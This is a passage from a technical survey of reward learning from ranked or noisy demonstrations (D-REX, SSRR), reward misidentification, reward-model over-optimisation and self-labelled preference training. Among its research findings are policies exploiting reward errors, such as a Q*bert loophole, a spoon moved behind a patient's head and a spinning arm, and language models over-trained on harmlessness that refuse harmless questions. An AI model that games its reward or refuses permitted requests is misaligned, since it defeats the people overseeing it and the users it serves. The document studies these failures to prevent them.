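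D-REX beat the best demonstration by 77 per cent on Hopper and by 418 per cent on HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah result is striking because adding noise to the clone produced a useful ranking even though the clone was much worse than the demonstration it copied. The Hopper result is less secure because the policy's returns had a standard deviation of 1,574, and generative adversarial imitation learning scored higher without any ranking.

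The average gain on Atari was 39 per cent, excluding Q\*bert, where the policy exploited a loophole that gives almost unlimited points. This average includes a gain of 226 per cent on Beam Rider and a loss of 168 per cent on Pong, where percentages mean little because scores can be negative. Gains on the other four games ranged from 11 to 85 per cent.

Brown, Goo and Niekum ran the control experiment with a constant reward because D-REX squashes its learned reward into the range from 0 to 1 before training the policy. Every extra moment of play therefore earns reward, so a policy could do well just by surviving. The constant reward failed completely on Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can keep the game going indefinitely by doing nothing, so the learned reward must have captured something about how to play these two games. On Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, however, the constant reward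 also beat the best demonstration. It accounts for about two thirds of D-REX's gain on Beam Rider, and its score on Q\*bert was twenty times that of the best demonstration.

The control did not cover the simulated robots, although survival matters a great deal on Hopper. In the usual version of the task, a run ends when the robot falls, and the robot can't stay up by standing still, so a policy trained only to survive learns to hop forward. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) switched off this rule in the experiments for *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, noting that with it on, any positive constant reward would correlate almost perfectly with the true one.

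Pong was the only task on which D-REX did worse than the demonstrations, and the constant reward also beat it there. Brown, Goo and Niekum do not explain why. One likely cause is that D-REX, like T-REX, preferred long games, because a reward that is positive at every step favours a close game over a quick win. That can't be the whole explanation, because the constant reward has the same flaw and did less badly.

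### What the order of the runs leaves out

D-REX knows exactly how much noise went into each run but uses only the order. Chen and colleagues show what this loses with an example of three runs. Let their noise levels be η₁ < η₂ < η₃ and their total learned rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the part of the Bradley-Terry penalty that depends on the middle run is

$$L(r_2) = \ln\left(1 + e^{r_2 - r_1}\right) + \ln\left(1 + e^{r_3 - r_2}\right).$$

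The first term is the penalty for comparing the middle run with the cleanest one, and the second is the penalty for comparing it with the noisiest. At the minimum, the derivative is zero:

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{r_1 - r_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r_2 - r_3}}.$$

The two sides are equal only if r₁ − r₂ = r₂ − r₃, and therefore

$$r_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_3}{2}.$$

The scores do not depend on the exact noise levels. If the cleanest run scores 10 and the noisiest scores 0, the middle run scores 5 whether it had 1 per cent noise or 50 per cent. But a driver who makes one random movement in a hundred will usually do almost as well as one who makes none.

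The proof is correct, but it describes D-REX's experiments only loosely. In the proof, each run has its own score, whereas D-REX's network scores states, and a run with 1 per cent noise passes through nearly the same states as a clean one. The noise levels in the experiments were also close to evenly spaced, and on the simulated robots D-REX never compared a run at 1 per cent noise with a clean run.

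Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, prove a more general limit on ranking methods. They construct datasets on which a ranking method like T-REX or D-REX has an error that does not shrink, while a method given a rough estimate of how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal can recover the reward almost exactly. Their method needs an upper bound on each demonstrator's shortfall, which a developer often won't know.

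### Fitting a curve to the noise

Chen and colleagues measured how noise affects performance by adding it to fully trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated control tasks. The relationship was usually an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness varied with the task and the policy. A sigmoid with four adjustable parameters fitted the results almost perfectly, with an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.812 for the relationship they attribute to D-REX:

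$$\sigma(\eta) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-k(\eta - x_0)}} + y_0.$$

Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR) estimates this curve without access to the true reward. It first applies adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to the demonstrations. This works like generative adversarial imitation learning, except that the second network contains a reward function, which gives higher scores to behaviour that more closely resembles the demonstrations. SSRR then adds different amounts of noise to the policy, scores the runs with this initial reward, and fits the sigmoid to those scores.

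Finally, SSRR discards the individual scores and trains a new reward to match the curve. For each run τ with noise level η, it minimises

$$\left( \sum_{t} \hat{r}(s_t, a_t) - \sigma(\eta) \right)^2.$$

Suppose the fitted curve has c = −100, k = 10, x₀ = 0.3 and y₀ = 100. The target is 95.3 for a clean run and 0.1 for a completely random one. It is 94.8 at 1 per cent noise and 11.9 at 50 per cent, whereas the midpoint rule would give 47.7 at both noise levels.

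The initial reward is unreliable on behaviour unlike the policy's own, and the noise is meant to produce such behaviour. Chen and colleagues therefore also add noise to the policy during adversarial training, so that the reward is trained on clumsy behaviour early on. They call this version Noisy-AIRL.

Chen and colleagues compared D-REX and SSRR on three simulated robots by measuring the correlation between predicted and true returns. D-REX normally gets its noisy runs from a behavior-cloned policy and SSRR gets them from Noisy-AIRL, but they tested each method with both sources. They averaged the correlations over five datasets.

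| Robot | D-REX, clone | SSRR, clone | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

SSRR with Noisy-AIRL was the most accurate combination on every robot, but the fitted curve was not always the reason. On Hopper, SSRR and D-REX both failed with runs from a clone and worked with runs from Noisy-AIRL, so the source of the runs mattered far more than the curve. On Ant, SSRR did well only with runs from Noisy-AIRL, while D-REX did worse with them than with runs from a clone.

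Policies trained on SSRR's rewards also scored higher than those trained on D-REX's. On HalfCheetah, the SSRR policy scored 2,853, the D-REX policy 1,619 and the demonstration 1,085. On Hopper, the SSRR policy scored 3,298, the D-REX policy 1,574 and the best demonstration 1,253. On Ant, the scores were 3,944, 2,185 and 1,202 in the same order. For each method, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward, a choice that a developer without the true reward could not make.

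They also taught a robot arm to hit a topspin shot in table tennis. They guided the arm by hand through five strokes, which they describe as slow, low over the net and short of topspin. The robot's shots travelled 32 per cent faster, and the ball's downward acceleration, their measure of topspin, was 14 per cent higher. This acceleration includes gravity, so the effect of spin alone must have risen by more; Chen and colleagues put the increase at 40 per cent. The robot succeeded in 75 per cent of its attempts, compared with 20 per cent for a policy trained with AIRL alone. However, the speed and spin figures cover only SSRR's successful shots. The demonstrations were also deliberately modest, so beating them does not show that the robot plays better than its teachers.

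### Does the shape of the curve matter?

In *Aux-AIRL*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), including D-REX co-author Scott Niekum, later tested which steps SSRR needs. They first removed the noise curve and trained the new reward to match AIRL's initial scores directly. The resulting policies scored below the demonstrations on both robots tested, with negative returns on HalfCheetah. SSRR's gain therefore depended on using the noise levels.

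The sigmoid was not essential. On Hopper, policies trained with a fitted straight line averaged 2,447 points over three runs, compared with 1,917 for the sigmoid. On HalfCheetah the sigmoid had the highest average, but its three runs scored 1,727, 2,419 and −699, so this is weak evidence in its favour. Fitting the curve to AIRL's scores was also unnecessary. When Cui and colleagues chose the curves by hand, the HalfCheetah average was 4,947 for a straight line and 3,376 for a sigmoid. A straight line puts 50 per cent noise halfway between clean and random play, which is where the midpoint theorem puts a middle run.

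Cui and colleagues suggest that D-REX and SSRR improve on the demonstrator mainly because they force the reward to fall as noise increases. Their experiments support this explanation better than Chen and colleagues', but used only two robots and three runs per setting. The robots also had nearly the same goal, to run faster, and a method can do well on such tasks even if it has only learned to get further away from random movement.

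### What the noise labels tell the learner

A learner cannot infer the goal of a task from the clone and its noise. The automatic labels add the designer's belief that disorder is bad. This belief is very informative for a robot that has to run, because running takes coordinated movement and noise destroys coordination. In other tasks it can be wrong or nearly uninformative.

D-REX's assumption that more noise means worse play is wrong when the demonstrator is worse than random. One of the experts in Syed and Schapire's driving test tried to hit other cars. Adding noise to a clone of that driver would probably reduce collisions, but D-REX would rank the safer runs lower. The assumption is also wrong when unpredictability is useful. A rock-paper-scissors player with exploitable habits would do better by choosing at random. In both cases, more noise improves play over at least part of the range,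 so D-REX would learn a reward that favors worse play.

Even a competent demonstrator can have consistent faults, and noise labels can reward them. The clumsy driver always brakes late, so late braking appears regularly in the runs with the least noise, and random commands disrupt it. If the network can recognise late braking, training on the labels will push it towards rewarding the habit. The learned reward will penalise late braking only if the resulting collisions outweigh that effect. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) make a related point in *Imitating the Imperfect* about people, who tend to struggle with particular skills rather than act randomly.

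In other tasks, ranking runs by noise level gives little information about what matters. If a clone rarely completes a long puzzle, runs at every noise level may fail equally, which makes their order meaningless. If a delivery robot should be both fast and gentle, noise makes it slower and rougher at once, so the labels contain no information about how much speed is worth giving up for a gentler ride. Similarly, replacing random words in an essay would produce labels that favour fluent text but would not help a model tell a true essay from a false one.

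In *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021), SSRR's developers Chen, Paleja and Gombolay later identified two weaknesses of using noise to produce rankings, even on running tasks. First, random commands do little harm while a robot is idle, so the damage depends on when the noise occurs. Second, the noisy runs may not include the worst behaviour. A simulated cheetah that moves randomly stays roughly where it is, but one that runs backwards scores lower.

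Another approach is to make worse policies on purpose by training imitators with fewer demonstrations, smaller networks, or a stronger penalty on the network's weights. On HalfCheetah, the weight penalty led to a policy that scored 8,022, compared with 1,246 for the best demonstration. On Ant, all three methods led to policies that scored below the average demonstration. One reason may be that a stronger penalty did not always make the imitator worse. Imitators trained on Ant with penalty strengths of 1 and 100 performed well, while one trained with a strength of 10 acted randomly, so ranking them by penalty strength would have put them in the wrong order.

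Pan and colleagues doubt the same assumption about noise, writing that a steady decline "may not hold in more complex domains". They do not test this, and D-REX's plots show a nearly steady decline on all nine of its tasks. But those tasks are short-term control problems and arcade games, so the plots are weak evidence about tasks with many stages, where one random action might cause failure while a hundred others have no effect.

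Researchers still use noise to produce labels. *PROF* (2025) describes a system that ranks reward functions written as code by a language model. The system adds random noise to the observations and actions in recordings of an expert. A reward function ranks higher the more often it scores the expert's original runs above the noisy copies and other stored runs. The assumption that noise makes a run worse is safer here than in D-REX because the recordings come from an expert, but a reward function could pass this test by rewarding only smooth movement.

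Pan and colleagues' own method avoids artificial noise by learning from several demonstrators of unequal skill. It sorts their actions into two groups but cannot tell which group is good without labels, so a person has to check at least one example. In their tests on Ant, checking one example worked nearly as well as checking five. D-REX needs the same information but gets it by assuming that more noise makes behavior worse. Asking a person takes very little effort and would catch a demonstrator who is worse than random.

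## Testing whether a learned reward holds beyond its data

A reward learned from rankings is useful only if it is also accurate for behaviour that nobody ranked. On Pong and Q\*bert, comparison with the game's score showed that the learned reward was poor, but most applications have no such score.

### A condition that guarantees improvement

In the paper that introduced D-REX, Brown and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for a learner to beat its demonstrator. They write the learned reward as a weighted sum of features of the state, r̂(s) = w · φ(s), where the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The features can be as complex as the activations inside a neural network. The true reward is r̂(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the learned reward's error in state s.

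Let J\* be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve and J_D the average return of the demonstrations, both under the true reward. The learned policy beats the demonstrations if

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,e_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the demonstrator's shortfall from the optimum. On the right, e_max is the largest absolute error in any state, and γ is the discount factor. The policy-optimisation error ε_Φ is the largest difference between the feature totals of the learned policy and those of the truly optimal policy.

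The proof splits the learned policy's own shortfall into two parts:

$$J^* - J(\hat\pi) = w \cdot (\mu^* - \hat\mu) + (E^* - \hat E).$$

Here μ\* and μ̂ are the feature totals of the optimal and learned policies, and E\* and Ê are the discounted totals of the errors along each policy's path. The feature term is at most ε_Φ because the weights add up to at most 1. The discount factors 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so each error total lies within e_max/(1 − γ) of zero, and the two totals differ by at most twice that. The learned policy therefore falls short of the optimum by no more than the right side of the condition, and it outperforms any demonstrator whose shortfall is larger than that.

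The policy-optimisation error also depends on the reward, since a policy that maximises a wrong reward perfectly may collect the wrong features. A small change to the proof gives a quantity that is easier to interpret, the gap δ between the learned policy's score on the learned reward and the best possible score on it. Replacing the true reward with the learned one changes any policy's return by at most e_max/(1 − γ). Applying this bound to both the optimal and learned policies shows that the learner's shortfall is at most δ + 2e_max/(1 − γ).

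With a discount γ of 0.99, 1/(1 − γ) is 100. A worst error of 0.01 per state can therefore reduce the return by up to 2, and an error of 0.05 can reduce it by up to 10. Suppose the best possible return is 90, the demonstrator averages 70 and the policy-optimisation error is 3. The demonstrator's shortfall of 20 exceeds 3 + 10, so a learner with a worst error of 0.05 is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator. The guarantee no longer holds once the worst error reaches 0.085, because 3 + 17 equals the shortfall.

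A worst error of 0.5 can lower the return by up to 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, so no demonstrator can fall more than 100 short of the best possible return, and the guarantee never applies. This must be so, because a reward of 0.5 in every state is never wrong by more than 0.5 yet carries no information.

### Why a developer can rarely check it

The worst error is the largest error over all states, including those that no demonstration visited. A test on held-out recordings cannot measure it, because they show the same kinds of behaviour as the training data. Errors in states that neither the learned nor the optimal policy visits do no harm, but the developer doesn't know in advance which states the learned policy will visit. Optimisation also pushes the policy towards states where the learned reward is too high.

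The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner can beat its demonstrator without meeting it. For example, if true rewards range from 0 to 1 and the learned reward is exactly half the true reward in every state, the worst error is 0.5. That is too large to guarantee any improvement, yet maximising the learned reward gives the optimal policy. Rewards fitted to comparisons can have this problem because their scale depends on how consistent the labels are. A developer who has some true rewards should rescale the learned rewards to match them before measuring the error.

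Some reward errors are harmless or even helpful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified language model trained by policy gradient, which makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A wrong score for an output that is initially very improbable hardly affects training. A score that is too low for a mediocre output can speed up progress, because the model might otherwise get stuck on that output for a long time. However, the paper's guarantee for improbable outputs weakens exponentially as training continues, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

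### How rankings narrow the possible rewards

If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, ranking run B above run A means that the weights must satisfy w · (μ_B − μ_A) > 0. Each ranked pair therefore divides the space of possible weights with a plane and rules out everything on one side. Brown and colleagues call the remaining volume the *reward ambiguity*.

A demonstration of the best behaviour also constrains the weights, but only by comparing that behaviour with the alternatives. A perfect lap does not show whether scraping the barrier is better or worse than stopping on the track. A reward of zero for both is consistent with the lap, but it gives the car no basis for choosing between them when something blocks the ideal line. A ranking that includes both failures shows how they compare. Because a complete ranking contains every constraint that the demonstration provides, it never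 leaves more ambiguity about the weights than the demonstration does.

Brown and colleagues also estimate how quickly the ambiguity shrinks. If each random constraint removes half of the wrong weights that remain, then removing *x* per cent of them takes

$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

constraints. For 99 per cent, *k* is 6.64, so seven constraints are enough, and they leave 1/128 of the wrong weights.

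The halving assumes that each constraint is equally likely to eliminate any wrong set of weights, but weights close to the true ones tend to survive because they agree with the true ones on nearly every pair. With two features and constraints in uniformly random directions, weights at an angle θ from the true ones survive each constraint with probability 1 − θ/π. Averaged over all angles, the share that survives *k* constraints is 1/(*k* + 1), so seven constraints remove only 87.5 per cent of the weights. The halving is more accurate with many features, at least at first, because most weights then lie nearly at right angles to the true ones.

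Real rankings are much less informative than random constraints, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge are infeasible to sample. T-REX's recordings form 66 pairs, but the order of the 11 pairs that are neighbours in the ranking implies the order of the other 55. If the reward is linear, those 55 rule out no additional reward functions.

The 11 comparisons may also repeat one another. Suppose each better run in the driving simulator is faster and smoother than the last by equal amounts. Every pair then gives the same constraint, that the weights on speed and smoothness add up to more than zero, so seven thousand such pairs rule out no more reward functions than one pair does. A weight of 1 on speed and −0.9 on smoothness fits them all, and a policy trained on that reward would learn to drive fast and roughly. Noise-generated rankings are prone to this problem because all their runs come from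 one cloned policy.

### Accurate rewards that lead to bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used three simulated tasks to test whether a large number of correct comparisons would produce a good reward. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot arm has to bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth or scratch an itch on the patient's arm.

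For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and added six levels of noise, as in D-REX, to produce runs of varying quality. They used the true reward to label every pair of runs, so the labels contained no mistakes. The 324 runs in the largest dataset gave 52,326 preferences, and another 60 runs gave 1,770 test pairs. After fitting a reward to the preferences, they trained one policy on it and another on the true reward, and averaged the results over three training runs.

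| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for the first policy | Learned reward's score for the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 0.10 | 0.83 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 0.60 | 0.99 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 0.01 | 0.97 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The last two columns show that the failure came from reward misidentification, not ordinary training failure. The learned reward scored the worse policy above the successful one on all three tasks, so a stronger optimiser would not have helped. If training had only failed to find good behaviour, the learned reward would have scored the successful policy higher.

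In the feeding task, the reward model learned a signed distance instead of an absolute one. Let *d* be the spoon's position in centimetres on a line through the patient's mouth, with zero at the mouth, negative values in front of the face and positive values behind it. The spoon should be close to the mouth, so the true reward for position is −|*d*|. Nearly all the training runs approached from the front, where *d* and −|*d*| are equal. For example, both are −30 when the spoon is 30 centimetres in front of the mouth. At 10 centimetres behind it, the true reward is −10, but a reward of *d* gives +10. The policy therefore learned to move the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In this simplified version, the learned reward is correct throughout the training data, but its error grows without limit as the spoon moves further behind the mouth.

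The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. The training data contained a slight correlation between joint speed and true reward, and the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. At ordinary speeds that weight made little difference, but the policy reached speeds far beyond any in the data. The same reward model correctly ranked a folded, motionless arm below one that reached the target.

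More comparisons of the same kind greatly improved success only on the feeding task. As their number rose from 780 to 52,326, success rose from 6 to 60 per cent on feeding, from 4 to 10 per cent on Reacher and from 0 to 1 per cent on itch scratching. Test accuracy improved on all three tasks.

### What makes misidentification more likely

Irrelevant inputs made the reward model more likely to learn accidental correlations. When Tien and colleagues removed inputs such as joint angles and speeds, performance on Reacher improved sharply. Removing inputs didn't help on the feeding task, because the spoon's position is relevant to the reward and the model had learned the wrong relationship between them.

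Withholding information from the reward model also did harm. In a separate feeding test, a policy trained with a reward model that could observe the food succeeded 97 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent when the reward model could not. The second policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time without observing the food, so the information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

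Tien and colleagues also simulated a ranker who sometimes chose the worse of two similar runs. Only about 3 per cent of the labels were wrong, and test accuracy stayed high, but the resulting policies were much worse. In these tests, some reward models with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5 per cent.

The mismatch between accuracy and behaviour also appeared in a direct comparison of the rewards using EPIC, a distance that ignores reward differences that cannot change the best policy. A larger reward network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the kind of behaviour in the training data (0.210 compared with 0.233), but further from it on the behaviour that appeared during policy training (0.707 compared with 0.598).

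HalfCheetah was an exception. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward ranked policies in roughly the same order as the true reward. The true reward on this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input. T-REX and D-REX had some of their clearest successes on HalfCheetah, so those successes are weak evidence about tasks with more complicated goals.

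Choosing more informative runs to compare may reduce the problem. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built grid-world tasks that contain false clues. In one, an agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Successful runs end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere. Their method picks the run whose rank would most reduce the model's uncertainty, then places it in a full ranking. On a version of this task with lava, their method's average return was 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. They ran each method only five times per task and describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

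### Over-optimisation

The spinning arm had moved far from the behaviour in its reward's training data. Policies usually move that far from the data gradually. At first, optimisation raises both the learned reward and the true reward. Past some point, the true reward may fall while the learned one keeps rising, which is called *over-optimisation*.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first detailed measurements of overoptimisation in language models. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the original one.

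One of their optimisation methods was best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The other was reinforcement learning. They measured how far each had moved from the starting model by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

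$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The coefficient α reflects the initial gain and β the damage from further optimization. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 responses. At that point the true reward has risen by 1, and at *d* = 4 it has fallen back to its starting value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

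Random error in the learned reward cannot explain the fall. Suppose the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the learned reward will then average 1 point above average on the true reward. Half the apparent gain is noise, but a higher learned score still means a higher expected true score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the data, and the reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where extra length helps.

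Reward models with more parameters or more training data led to better true scores, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising KL divergence from the starting model had the same effect as stopping early. It did not increase the true reward at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings. When Tien and colleagues penalised departures from the training data in their robot tasks, the policies got worse. They suspect that the policy exploited errors in the network that estimated the divergence.

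Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences are used in place of the true reward. Correcting for response length did not prevent over-optimisation.

### How much more data helps

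Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by treating the choice of a response as picking the largest of many random numbers. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of *N* responses is about σ√(2 ln *N*) above average. A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* responses and gives no information about the rest. Combining this limit with a limit *K* on the KL divergence gives

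$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where *p* is the probability that a given response is suitable for a given prompt.

Under this bound, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the largest possible gain by only about 40 per cent. The formula also suggests that the amount of optimisation, *K*, should grow roughly with ln *M*. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, or about ten times as many responses in best-of-*n* sampling.

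To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward and trained much smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. For the smallest, the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak true reward, plain ln *M* explained 99.0 per cent, and growth in proportion to *M* explained 57.1 per cent. The experiments therefore show that returns diminish quickly but do not establish the exact formula. They also covered only selecting or reweighting responses that the starting model had already written, and not the case where reinforcement learning changes the model until it writes new kinds of responses.

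### Checks before optimisation

Low accuracy on held-out comparisons can reveal a bad reward model, but high accuracy doesn't show that a reward model is good. In reinforcement learning experiments with language models, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similarly good results. When the reward model and the policy had different starting models or training prompts, performance dropped, and even top-scoring reward models often failed to help. Shang and colleagues predicted final performance better by giving more weight to errors that are harmful according to their theory, but the correlation could still be weak.

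A more demanding test uses runs better than the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues got such runs from policies trained for longer on the true reward. A developer without that reward could ask an expert for a few good runs, or have people rank the best runs from early training.

The rank correlation should also be computed separately for the best runs, because a high overall value can hide a failure among them. If a learned reward orders 20 runs correctly except that it reverses the best five, only 10 of the 190 pairs are wrong. Kendall's τ is then 0.89 overall but −1 among the best five. Optimisation would push the policy in the wrong direction just as it begins to exceed its teacher. The test runs should also vary in how they succeed and fail. A few runs with the spoon behind the patient's head would have exposed the error in the feeding reward.

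Good behaviour from one policy doesn't prove the learned reward is right. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a learned reward for a simple grid world differed substantially from the true one, yet policies trained on either had almost identical returns. In a changed environment, the learned reward favoured behaviour that would have earned nothing under the true reward.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, recommend testing a finished reward by training a new policy on it from scratch. Researchers usually evaluate the policy that trained alongside the reward, but they show that a reward can do well on that test and then fail to train a new policy. A short training run may also not reveal a problem. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on the rewards reached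 near-optimal performance in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management, but the glucose policy deteriorated with substantially more training steps.

### Checks during optimisation

A developer cannot detect over-optimisation from the learned reward alone, so they need to measure the true reward occasionally while the policy trains. When human judgement is the true standard, people can compare outputs from the current policy with outputs from an earlier version, without knowing which is which. If the learned reward has risen but people no longer prefer the newer outputs, the developer should stop training and return to the earlier version. With 100 independent comparisons, the standard error of the preference rate is about 5 percentage points, so this test can detect a large decline but not a small one.

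A second reward model, trained separately, can be a cheaper way to spot problems between human checks. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes language models trained to be both harmless and helpful. When the training put most weight on harmlessness, the models refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yoghurt. The reward model used to train them gave these refusals positive scores, but a separate reward model not used in their training gave them negative scores. Two reward models trained on similar data may make the same mistake, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a human check.

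The most direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's own outputs and refit the reward. Before training on these comparisons, the developer must use them to test the current reward if they are to show how accurate it is on the policy's outputs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports this accuracy separately from accuracy on an existing dataset.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of new comparisons with small language models, treating a larger reward model's scores as the true reward. In the first round, the true reward eventually collapsed below zero as the policy moved away from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar distances, and the gap between learned and true reward had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation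 remained after the fourth.

The best results came from keeping the comparisons from every round and restarting the policy from the original model each time. When training continued from an over-optimised policy, the policy often failed to recover, even with a better reward.

Tien and colleagues had less success with new comparisons. They repeatedly sampled ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the original runs, and updated both the reward and the policy. After 50 rounds, test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly. They kept training the same policy from round to round, which Wolf and colleagues found risky, but neither experiment shows whether restarting it would have been enough to fix the problem. A developer who refits a reward should repeat the human checks on the new policy, since a lower test error does not show that the fault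 is gone.

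## Training a model on preferences it labels itself

People can correct a learned reward by comparing the policy's new outputs, but they have to do this again each time the policy changes. Self-training replaces much of this work with pseudo-labels, which a model generates itself. It has two main forms. In one, a reward model labels pairs that nobody has compared and retrains on the labels it is most confident about. In the other, a single language model writes several answers to each prompt, grades them, and trains on its own grades.

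### Labelling only the clear cases

A robot in training produces far more behaviour than a teacher can compare. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, use some of the leftover behaviour to train the reward model. They start from PEBBLE, a refinement of Christiano and colleagues' method. For every pair the teacher labels, SURF draws ten unlabelled pairs from the robot's stored experience. The segment with the higher total learned reward becomes the winner, but the pair counts in training only if the winner's Bradley-Terry probability P exceeds a threshold τ:

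$$L = L_{\text{teacher}} + \lambda \, \mathbb{1}[P > \tau] \, L_{\text{pseudo}}.$$

Both losses are the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. The bracketed term is 1 for a confident pair and 0 for any other, and λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets the weight of the pseudo-labels. Park and colleagues set τ to 0.99 or 0.999, depending on the task. For a pair to count as confident, the two totals therefore have to differ by at least ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.6, or by 6.9 at the stricter setting.

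Training on a pair this clear changes the model little, since the strength of each adjustment is 1 − P, or 0.01. SURF makes the adjustment stronger by cropping. It labels the pair using the full segments, then cuts both to the same random length and trains on the shorter versions. If a gap of 4.6 is spread evenly over a segment, a crop three quarters as long has a gap of 3.45. P is then 0.97, and the adjustment is three times as strong. Cropping applies the label from an easy comparison to a slightly harder one, assuming the teacher would still prefer the same segment.

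The teacher, meanwhile, gets the difficult pairs. SURF trains three reward models and asks the teacher about segments on which they disagree.

Park and colleagues tested the method on six robot-arm tasks and three walking or running tasks. On the window-opening task, SURF needed 400 comparisons to match a standard algorithm trained on the true reward, whereas PEBBLE needed 2,500. SURF matched that algorithm on four of the six arm tasks. In a walking task with 100 comparisons, pseudo-labels and cropping each improved on PEBBLE, and combining them worked best. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 made the results worse.

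The teacher in these tests was a program that compared true rewards, so it made no mistakes that the pseudo-labels could copy. People do make mistakes, and Tien and colleagues' robot tests showed how much harm even a few wrong labels can do. Park and colleagues showed that confident pseudo-labels can save a teacher's time, but they measured how well the robots performed, not how often those labels were right.

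### Confident labels for language

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to text. Its reward model is a language model that reads a prompt with two responses, A and B, and predicts the letter of the better one. The probability it assigns to that letter is its confidence. After training on the labelled pairs, the model labels the unlabelled pairs, keeps those with a confidence of at least 0.8, and trains on them together with the original labelled pairs. It then labels the whole unlabelled set again. He, Wang and colleagues stress that the threshold is essential, because a model that trains on all its own labels performs as it did before.

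They created an unlabelled set by hiding most of the labels in a collection of about 700,000 pairs. They gave Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, a quarter of the labels, and Meta's larger Llama 3 8B a sixteenth, or about 44,000.

In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) start with 15 per cent of the labels and change the confidence rule during training. Their reward model gives each answer its own probability of being good. At first, a pair qualifies if one answer is above 0.55 and the other below 0.45. Once too few pairs pass, the rule switches to pairs whose probabilities differ by at least 0.3, even if the model rates both answers as good or both as bad. For example, answers at 0.56 and 0.44 pass only the early rule, while answers at 0.95 and 0.60 pass only the later one. Training stops when too few pairs pass either rule.

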